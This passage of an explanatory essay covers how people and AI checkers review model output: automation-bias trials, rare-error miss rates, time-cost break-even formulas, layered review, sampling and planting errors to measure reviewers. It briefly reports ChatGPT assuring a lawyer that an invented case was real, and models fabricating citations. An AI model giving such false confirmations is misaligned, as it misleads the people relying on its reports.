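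Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

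| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were about equally accurate. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. All of them could see the image, so access to the evidence wasn't enough to prevent errors. But a mammogram requires interpretation, while a lawyer checking "30 days" against clause 9 only has to read a number. The experiment is therefore a better guide to errors of judgment, such as misjudging whether an earlier decision covers the client's situation.

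In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed one task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to recommend a brand for investment. Without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short training session on using it.

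A current model would probably solve that problem, so the percentages are out of date. The effect on presentation may have lasted. Graders rated the recommendations of consultants who used GPT-4 as better argued, whether or not they had chosen the right brand. A manager reviewing the slides would therefore have seen more wrong answers, argued more persuasively.

Wrong advice from newer models still affects the people who read it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

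The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light. Still, the result suggests that these physicians could recognize some of the missed errors once something drew their attention to the right case. The light would help less with an error that all three rating models shared, and a false green light might even discourage a reviewer from looking.

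### Long and confident answers

A fluent answer may be harder to doubt than a bare suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. Dratsch and colleagues showed their readers a rating with no written reasoning, and the readers still deferred to it. Fluency therefore can't be the whole explanation for automation bias.

The evidence about length is better. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Most participants couldn't have answered the questions themselves. Participants generally overestimated how accurate the answers were.

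The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answer but didn't make it more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model to explain itself can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. Three extra paragraphs on why notice periods matter, for example, wouldn't support an answer of "30 days". An explanation is useful for checking if it contains something to check, such as a clause number or a calculation.

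People also became better at telling which answers to trust when the researchers rewrote the explanations so that expressions of doubt matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. Users of most leading services can't reproduce this, because providers hide those probabilities.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. It also finds that adding an explanation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Both findings are a concern for long research reports, which can be hard to verify because each claim may rest on a different document.

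### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In all the trials, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases, much more often than the best current models are wrong on many kinds of question. Rare errors may be harder to catch, because reviewers get used to finding none.

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, partly transparent objects, much as an airport screener searches a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

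In the last condition, the searchers gave up sooner, though the tools were no harder to see. People learn from recent experience how long to look, and when almost every image is empty, a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right. When tools were rarest, the searchers gave up in less time than it took, on average, to find one.

At these percentages, the number of missed tools in 1,000 images does not simply rise with the miss rate.

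| Images with a tool, per 1,000 | Share of tools missed | Tools missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

As the tools became rarer, the searchers missed a much larger share of them but far fewer in total. If a model's errors followed the same pattern, a more accurate model would leave fewer mistakes in the finished work, even with a less attentive reviewer. Someone who stopped looking altogether when tools were rarest would miss 10, while the attentive searchers missed 35 when tools were most common. It is reasonable to worry that better models will lower the reviewer's catch rate, but it doesn't follow that more errors will reach the client.

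A firm should still worry about the last three. One invented case can make a client lose a hearing date. A firm that expects its reviewers to catch 93% of errors because they did so on an older model's drafts will trust them too much.

Other researchers disputed the cause of the effect. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The searchers had often noticed the rare target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year using harder images, and letting searchers correct their answers didn't solve the problem.

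The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when the researchers slipped the images into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 12% in a test session in which half of the images showed cancer.

Checking text differs from searching an image in ways that could make rare errors easier or harder to catch. A screener can see a tool in a bag by looking at the right spot, but a wrong notice period looks exactly like a right one, so rereading the sentence won't reveal the error. The reviewer has to check the source, and one who gives up early doesn't open it. Once the source is open, the rarity of errors should have less effect on a simple comparison of two numbers than on a search through a cluttered image.

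Searchers in the laboratory also got immediate feedback when they missed something, whereas a lawyer who approves a false description of a case may never find out. Each uncaught error then looks like another correct answer and strengthens the habit of not checking. Nobody in these experiments was reading prose, so applying their miss rates to contracts or research reports would be a guess. The tendency to look less carefully after a long run of clean results is much more likely to apply there too.

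### Where reviewers did well

The most encouraging trial, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, randomly assigned general cardiologists to work with or without AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. When supervising the model, they caught its hallucinations in most cases. Cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments.

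The cardiologists were well placed to catch hallucinations because they knew the field and had the patient's test results to compare with the response. They often described the hallucinations as mild. In one example, the model reported a feature of a heart scan that the scan's report didn't explicitly mention, which a reader could quickly check with the report open. The 6.5% figure includes only hallucinations the cardiologists reported, so it excludes any that none of them noticed.

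The cardiologists also found that AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. That is useful, but reviewers still have to spot the error themselves. The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether one of the fake cases was real, and its answer was yes.

People are fairly good at comparing a specific claim with a specific source. The two graduate students who did this for the HalluHard study rarely disagreed. They would probably have disagreed more often if they had approved claims carelessly, though their agreement doesn't prove they were right. The defendants' lawyers in *Leiske* had a similar task, with known citations and a reason to distrust them, and they found the errors in five days.

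Expert knowledge doesn't always improve the combined result of a person and a model, because the person can reject good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output sharply reduced the gains, so the physicians the model helped also depended on it being right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone on the same kind of case. Some of those physicians must have seen a better answer than their own and not used it.

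## When checking costs more than the model saves

Even a reviewer who catches every error spends time checking, which reduces the time the model saves. When a job needs thorough checking, the model may save no time at all.

### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that in law, checking a model's output will often cost more than the model saves. He reasons that language models have no built-in connection to the facts and that users can't see how a model reaches its answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court, so they have to check everything a model gives them. The model's net value is therefore what it saves minus what the checking costs.

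The paradox is that the more time a model saves, the more checking its work tends to need. A model that drafts a brief saves more time than one that corrects its grammar, but a mistake in the brief does more harm, so the lawyer has to check it more carefully. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value "will often be negligible", in a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis.

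Above the Law gives a hypothetical example in which a model does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes per citation. Checking would take the full ten hours at 24 minutes per citation, but at 6 minutes the lawyer would still save more than seven hours. The argument therefore depends on how long checking takes in practice, which Yuvaraj didn't measure in the paper.

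Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner's reply, objects that lawyers verify everything anyway, including junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. This is partly right. A lawyer who researches by hand also has to read the cases, so reading them isn't extra work, and a model can still save time on searching and drafting. But a model can also add work by inventing cases. In a comment under the article, another lawyer points out that ruling out an invented case can take a while, because you are never going to find it.

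### Which answers are easier to check than to produce

Some answers take much longer to find than to check. Finding the notice period in a long contract might take twenty minutes, but if the model has given the clause number, reading the clause takes one minute. A programmer can spend a day on a function that a good set of tests checks in seconds.

Mathematics is the extreme case of work that is easier to check than to produce, because a computer can check a formal proof however long it took to find. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes building legal AI the same way, with a program that rejects any argument it can't verify. But legal questions often allow competing readings, and a lawyer checking an argument about such a question has to weigh it much as its author should have.

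Checking is also slow when the model may have left something out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that the only way to find a controlling case that the model missed is to do the research again. Similarly, if a model lists the contracts that a change of ownership would affect, a reviewer can quickly confirm that each one belongs on the list, but has to read all the other contracts to confirm that none is missing.

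The same output can save hours for a lawyer who wants a few leads but no time for one who needs a complete list.

### A break-even rule

Using a model pays when

$$H > P + V + rR + qC$$

Here $H$ is the time the work takes by hand, $P$ is the time spent prompting and $V$ is the time spent checking. The chance of having to redo the work is $r$, and redoing it takes time $R$. The chance that an error gets past the check is $q$, and $C$ is the cost of that error, converted into minutes.

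A task might take 120 minutes by hand. With a model, the user might spend 5 minutes prompting and 30 minutes checking. If one draft in four is so poor that the user has to redo the whole task by hand, that adds 30 minutes on average. The total is then 65 minutes, which saves 55. If checking means rereading every source and takes 100 minutes, the total rises to 135, which is 15 minutes longer than doing the task by hand. The break-even point is 85 minutes of checking.

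Suppose there is also a 1% chance per task that a serious error gets past the 30-minute check and takes 100 hours to fix. That adds an average of 60 minutes per task, which is more than the whole saving.

| Minutes per task | Prompting | Checking | Redoing | Missed errors | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short check | 5 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 55 |
| Rereading every source | 5 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 135 | −15 |
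| Short check, with a 1% chance of a 100-hour error | 5 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 125 | −5 |

The loss in the last row is easy to overlook because 99 tasks in 100 go well. Someone who did 50 of these tasks would have about a 60% chance of never encountering the serious error, and in that case would believe the model had saved almost 46 hours.

People make mistakes by hand too, so $q$ should count only the extra errors that come from using the model. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, avoids having to guess how much harm an error does by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. In the example, 55 divided by 0.01 is 5,500 minutes, or about 92 hours, saved for each extra error. The user then only has to decide whether a missed error would be worse than losing that much time.

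Lijo applies this to the consulting experiment in which GPT-4 users more often recommended the wrong brand. Users who were also trained in prompting finished in 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for consultants without AI, but they were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo, an assumption few clients would accept for an investment decision.

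A user can apply the same division to decide whether to skip the check. In the 120-minute task, skipping it cuts the total from 65 minutes to 5, but the faulty quarter of the drafts then go out uncorrected. Dividing the 60 minutes saved by 0.25 gives 240, so skipping the check saves time only if a faulty draft takes less than four hours on average to fix. That may be true of a list of ideas for a meeting but is unlikely for a court filing.

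Deciding whether to check requires a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong. Lijo tested the effect of a bad estimate by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Claude let no wrong figure through when given the true error rate. But when told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an expected 135 minutes per brief from missed errors.

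Checking can also be a waste. In another part of the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 briefs with no planted errors, and Sonnet checked every line and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long, with no gain in accuracy. The reviewer was software working with invented costs, so neither result measures how people behave. But people don't know the error rate either. Williams found that New York's rules and guidance on legal AI repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured.

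### What happens when review time counts

OpenAI's GDPval test covers realistic work from 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's version. OpenAI also reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but Axios noted in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that those figures cover only the model's running time and price.

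Experts judged GPT-5's work better than a human expert's 39% of the time. If the user reviews one draft and redoes the task by hand in the other 61% of cases, a task takes 360 minutes on average: 4.5 for the model, 109 for review and 246 for redoing the work. This is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. The user can also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

| Model | Judged better than the expert's work | Speed, model alone | Speed with review, one try | Speed with review, repeated tries |
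|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

An expert using GPT-4o, the fastest model in the table, would have been slower than one working without AI, because most drafts failed and the expert still had to review each one. GPT-5 cut costs by a factor of 1.18 with one try and 1.63 with repeated tries.

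These figures are calculations, and some of their assumptions favor the model while others count against it. One that counts against it is that the user redoes every draft that isn't better than the expert's own work. When other experts rated a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the expert's work, they called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the user redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast as working by hand.

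However, the calculations assume that reviewers catch every bad draft, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts put about 3% of the losing drafts in that category, which includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

Lijo points out that review time also limits the possible speedup. If every GPT-5 draft had been usable, the expert would still have spent 109 minutes reviewing each one, so the work could have gone at most 3.56 times as fast. Newer models produce better work and should come closer to that limit, but they can't pass it unless reviewing gets faster.

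### Studies that recorded working time

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) includes recorded times for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone, counting prompting, waiting, review and correction. Their work also seems to have been better. An AI judge found that another model, GLM 5.2, working alone, matched or beat the AI-assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work. Different people worked with and without AI, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the two groups.

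The best-known trial in programming comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Lijo reanalyzed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, though AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. After code review, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

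METR (2026) estimates that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they used AI tools from late 2025 (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change. The true gain could be much larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most. In a progress report, METR (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task harder to measure.

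Asking people how much time they save isn't a good substitute for measuring it. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their speedup by about 40 percentage points. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgment. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers said they had saved and the change in their output.

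The timed results suggest that Yuvaraj's hypothesis is too pessimistic for professional work in general, at least with 2026 models. But none of these studies measures legal research separately, so the hypothesis could still hold there, where the duty to check is strictest.

### When someone else does the checking

A sender can make a task look quicker by leaving the checking to a colleague. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% had received some in the past month, according to Fortune (2025). BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the loss at 1 hour 56 minutes per incident and $186 a month for each affected employee. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*,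 cite similar survey figures of 38% of workers and 3.4 hours a month.

Recipients would have spent most of that time even if the sender hadn't used AI. A BetterUp scientist told AB magazine that the extra time is only about 20 minutes per incident. If the money scales with the time, the extra cost is about $32 a month instead of $186. All these figures are based on workers' own estimates and cover whatever AI tools their colleagues used.

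Even a 20-minute loss can matter if enough people receive the work. If the sender saves an hour and one colleague loses 20 minutes, the firm still saves 40 minutes. If four colleagues each lose 20 minutes, the firm loses 20 minutes overall, although the sender still seems to have saved an hour.

Unchecked court filings also pass work on to other people. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT, while courts face more filings and more citations per filing. When a law firm calculates what a model saves, it will normally leave out the hours that judges and opposing lawyers spend looking for its fake cases, unless a court orders it to pay for that time.

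## How to design the review steps

Nobody can check everything equally thoroughly and still save time, so a review procedure has to focus on the claims where an error would do the most harm. Trials and tests support some of the steps below. Others rest on professional practice, or only on reasoning from the kinds of mistakes models and reviewers make.

### Before using the model

The person in charge of the task should write down what harm an error would do, who would be responsible for it, and whether anyone could undo it. If the lawyer's letter gives a notice period of 30 days and the contract provides for 60, the client might have to pay for an extra month, and the lawyer who signed the letter would be responsible. The draft is easy to correct, but once the letter has gone out, correcting it may depend on the other side's goodwill.

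An organization can't name the software as the responsible party. *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026) reports a lawyer's advice to Korean companies and gives the example of Air Canada. The airline argued unsuccessfully in 2024 that its chatbot, which had given wrong information, was a separate legal entity.

Some tasks should stop at this point. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) advises against routine use of a language model in intensive care for drug doses, ventilator settings or triage, where a mistake can do irreversible harm within minutes. It also warns of "tier creep", in which a clinician starts with a harmless job, such as drafting a handover note, and gradually lets the output influence treatment. When the task changes, someone needs to reconsider how much harm an error could do.

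The right amount of checking also depends on how often the model is wrong, which users usually have to guess. It is safer to guess too high. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the later cost of missed errors. Someone who thinks they are ten times more common loses only about 7. (Both figures assume that errors are common enough for checking to be worthwhile.)

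Sharpton and colleagues suggest trying the prompt on a case with a known answer. A prompt that fails on that case isn't fit for questions whose answers nobody can check, though passing proves little. They also advise telling the model not to supply citations when the user can get them from a reference manager, which removes the easiest opportunity to invent one. All this preparation is based on practice and reasoning, and no trial has tested it.

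### Match each claim to a check

One sentence can contain several kinds of claim. A model might write that clause 9 requires "sixty days' written notice", that notice served on 1 March therefore expires on 30 April, and that the client should serve it now. A lawyer reviewing this has to open clause 9, search the contract for the quoted words, recalculate the date and decide whether serving notice now is wise. The lawyer also has to check for omissions, such as an exception in a schedule.

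| Claim | Check | What the check rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Confirm that the source exists, then open it and read the passage that should support the claim | Tests of models' citations, and court cases |
| Quotation | Search the source for the exact words, then read the text around them | Reasoning |
| Number | Find each input in its source, then recalculate | Practice, and a test with software reviewers |
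| Code | Run tests with known answers, including empty and extreme inputs, and have a person decide the expected results | Software practice |
| Summary | Compare each statement with the source, then go through the source for points the summary omits | Tests with deleted text |
| Judgment | Form a view before reading the model's | Reasoning from trials in which wrong advice misled people |

For numbers, the instructions should ask reviewers to record the page or line of the source, because a general warning to be careful may change nothing. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, Claude corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 missed errors came from reviews in which it never looked up such a line. In one version, Lijo again understated the drafter's error rate but told Claude to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of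 those 40 reviews, Claude noted that the stated rate was unverified and then looked up nothing. People may respond differently to warnings, but they also have to open the source to correct a figure from it.

Summaries need a check in both directions, from summary to source and from source to summary, because omissions are hard to see. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting it, and had AI systems review the papers. Together, the systems found 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

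Reviewers can catch omissions by listing what a summary must contain before they read it. For a contract, the list might cover notice, termination, renewal, liability and any schedule that changes these terms. The reviewer then looks for each item in the summary and, if it is missing, in the contract. Someone who reads the summary first tends to look for the topics it covers.

The same reasoning applies to judgments. A lawyer who has already written two sentences on whether to serve notice can compare them with the model's advice. The trials in which physicians and radiologists did worse after seeing wrong suggestions didn't test this remedy, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Writing down a view first also takes up some of the time the model saves, so it makes most sense for the few judgments on which the outcome depends. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025) makes the related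 argument that, under lawyers' ethical duties, verification requires a person's own legal reasoning and judgment as well as checks for hallucinations.

### Put the checks in order

Heydari and Alavi (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* that no single method catches every kind of error, and they recommend several layers of checks, including human review. Only 5 of the 21 sources they reviewed were empirical studies, so this is closer to a professional consensus than a tested result.

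Rule-based checks should come first because they cheaply weed out invented sources. People should then read the real ones.

*AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) specifies this order for AI-drafted course material, with automated checks first, then review by subject experts, then a permanent audit record. The automated checks found no invalid references among 268, but only 5 of 10 chapters met the target for introducing material in a sensible order. The records don't yet fully show that the experts signed off. This is one program's account of its own practice, and it illustrates how easily a team can finish the automated checks and leave the human review incomplete.

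A team that also uses models as checkers can run them between these two stages, and should look into each checker's objections instead of taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

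At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who investigated every disagreement would have missed at most 1.6% of the questions, assuming the investigation always found the right answer. Litvak's results also support collecting objections. The best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a team gains more from adding a different model than from repeating one.

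Collecting objections takes time, however. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms, and some comments that matched no planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers.

Human reviewers need to work independently of each other. A partner who starts from an associate's notes will tend to look where the associate looked, so the partner should start from the draft and the sources and read the notes afterward. This advice rests on reasoning about shared mistakes, since none of the studies described here compared reading the notes first with reading them afterward.

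Reviewers also need time. At six minutes each, checking 40 citations takes four hours, so a partner who receives the brief an hour before the deadline can check only ten. The Delaware lawyer who received a filing at the last minute faced this problem. A firm can prevent it by setting an internal deadline that leaves enough time to check every claim in the draft.

Reviewers need to know which claims no software has checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. She was mistaken, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. The draft should come with a list that gives the status of each claim in words, such as "case exists, passage not read", because a check mark could mean either that the case exists or that it supports the claim.

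### What two reviews leave behind

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If $p$ is the chance that one citation is wrong and $n$ is the number of citations, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model gets each of the 40 items in this brief right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33%.

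An associate who catches 80% of errors lowers the chance that a given citation is wrong from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of at least one error in the brief falls to about 8%. If a partner then catches 90% of the remaining errors, the chance per citation falls to 0.02% and the chance for the brief to about 0.8%.

The last figure is too optimistic. The partner may catch 90% of the errors in an unchecked draft but far fewer of those the associate missed, because the associate has already removed the easy ones. Both lawyers may also fail to check the same famous case because they think they know it, or accept the same false description because it fits their argument.

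The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for pairs of models can estimate how many errors get past both reviewers. The associate misses 20% of errors and the partner misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure for models' written answers, 5% do. In the worst case, the associate also misses everything the partner misses, and 10% get past both.

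| Stage | Chance that a given citation is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 1% | 33% |
| After the associate | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| After the partner, if misses are unrelated | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| After the partner, with a correlation of 0.25 | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| After the partner, in the worst case | 0.1% | 3.9% |

The second review is worthwhile in every case, but it may leave two to five times as many faulty briefs as the simple calculation gives. The correlation of 0.25 comes from software, and the correlation for two lawyers could be higher or lower. A firm could estimate the correlation for its own reviewers by giving two of them the same draft with known errors and counting how many both miss.

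Giving the reviewers different methods should reduce the overlap. The associate could open every source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. The partner could read the brief as the opposing lawyer would and look for the authority that hurts the argument most, which may also catch omissions.

### Recheck everything after one error

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over drafts, but they often cluster because one bad search or careless session can affect a whole document. Suppose all the errors come from one brief in ten, and each citation in such a brief has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average error rate over all briefs is still 1%, but only about 10% of briefs contain an error, and those briefs have about four errors each on average.

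Under these assumptions, a reviewer who opens one source and finds an error should expect about 3.9 more among the other 39 citations. If errors were spread evenly, the expected number would be 0.39. One confirmed error is therefore a good reason to recheck the whole document, including the parts that have already passed review.

Real cases look more like the clustered version. 정 reports that Deloitte removed 14 of the 141 references, almost exactly 10%, from its report for the Australian government. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research USA* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, eleven filings contained fabricated citations, nonexistent quotations and misstatements of law. One of those filings was a motion for sanctions. These cases became public because they were bad, so they exaggerate how strongly errors cluster. Still, a firm that finds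 an error should recheck other documents that the same person produced with the same tool.

### When a sample is enough

For bulk work, such as filling in 10,000 database records, a team can check a random sample and estimate the error rate for the rest. If 1% of the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random records would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A team that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit when the sample contains no errors.

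| Items checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The size of the whole batch hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. These limits come from mathematics, so they need no trial, but they depend on how the team takes and checks the sample.

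The sample must be random, because the first 300 records may all come from one well-organized client. If 200 of the 10,000 records come from handwritten forms, a random sample of 300 will include only about six of them, so the team should sample those records separately. The reviewer must also be able to recognize errors. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, finding no errors in 300 records supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate instead of 1%.

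The American Bar Association gives the example of a lawyer who tests a tool on some contracts before relying on it for many. This is a form of sampling, so the number of contracts tested matters a lot. If a test on 20 contracts found no errors, the tool's error rate could still be as high as 14%.

Lijo uses the same method to decide when a team can stop reviewing every output. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs are treated as independent. That assumption is generous, because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. At the costs assumed in the experiment, full review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the team could have skipped it. Where the acceptable error rate is 0.85%, a team would need about 352 error-free drafts before it could stop full review.

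Checking a sample of citations is not enough for a court filing. If one of 40 citations is wrong and a lawyer checks ten at random, the lawyer has a 75% chance of missing it. Checking the other 30 is feasible, and under Florida's rule, the lawyer's signature covers every authority in the document.

Sampling is just as unsuitable for prescriptions. Even if reviewers found no errors in a sample of 300, almost 100 in every 10,000 prescriptions could still be wrong. Correct prescriptions for most other patients would not help a patient who received the wrong dose. A hospital can use sampling to monitor whether its system is getting worse, but a qualified person still has to check each prescription before the patient takes the drug.

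### Plant errors to measure reviewers

The 80% and 90% catch rates in the calculation were assumptions. A firm can measure its own rates by planting known errors in copies of real drafts and counting how many its reviewers find. Researchers have used this method in trials with physicians and in tests of software, so it has a good record as a measure. Those trials didn't address whether measuring reviewers makes them better.

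*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each research paper and three copies with planted errors. The clean copy shows how often a reviewer objects to something correct. The planted errors covered four types (general, mathematical, numerical and citation) and three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. Each faulty copy normally contained only four errors, one of each type, since real papers probably don't contain dozens.

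A firm could adapt this by planting one to three errors in some drafts and none in others. Too many errors would make reviewers more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how well they do in ordinary work. The set should include a real case with a false description and a deleted exception, as well as an invented case that anyone would catch by looking it up. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and making it harder required deleting text.

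The planted errors also shouldn't stand out in the draft itself. In Lijo's experiment, Claude caught 89% of the wrong figures that belonged to another company in the same brief, because the same number appeared twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of errors of other types.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A firm will usually have to combine results from several reviewers or months, and a difference of one or two errors is too small to rank two associates by.

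The same method works for automatic checkers, which also need a test for false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes both tests for a program that looks for mistakes in published AI research. Researchers examined by hand all 316 possible mistakes the program had flagged in 60 papers to find out how many were real. They also planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and ran the program three times on each paper to find out how many it missed.

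Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and use separate copies, so that none of them reaches a client.

### Keep records and retest after updates

A useful record contains the model's name and version, the date, the prompt, any documents the user supplied, and the output. Saving only the prompt isn't enough, because running it again may produce a different answer. The record should also show who checked each important claim, which source they used, and what they changed.

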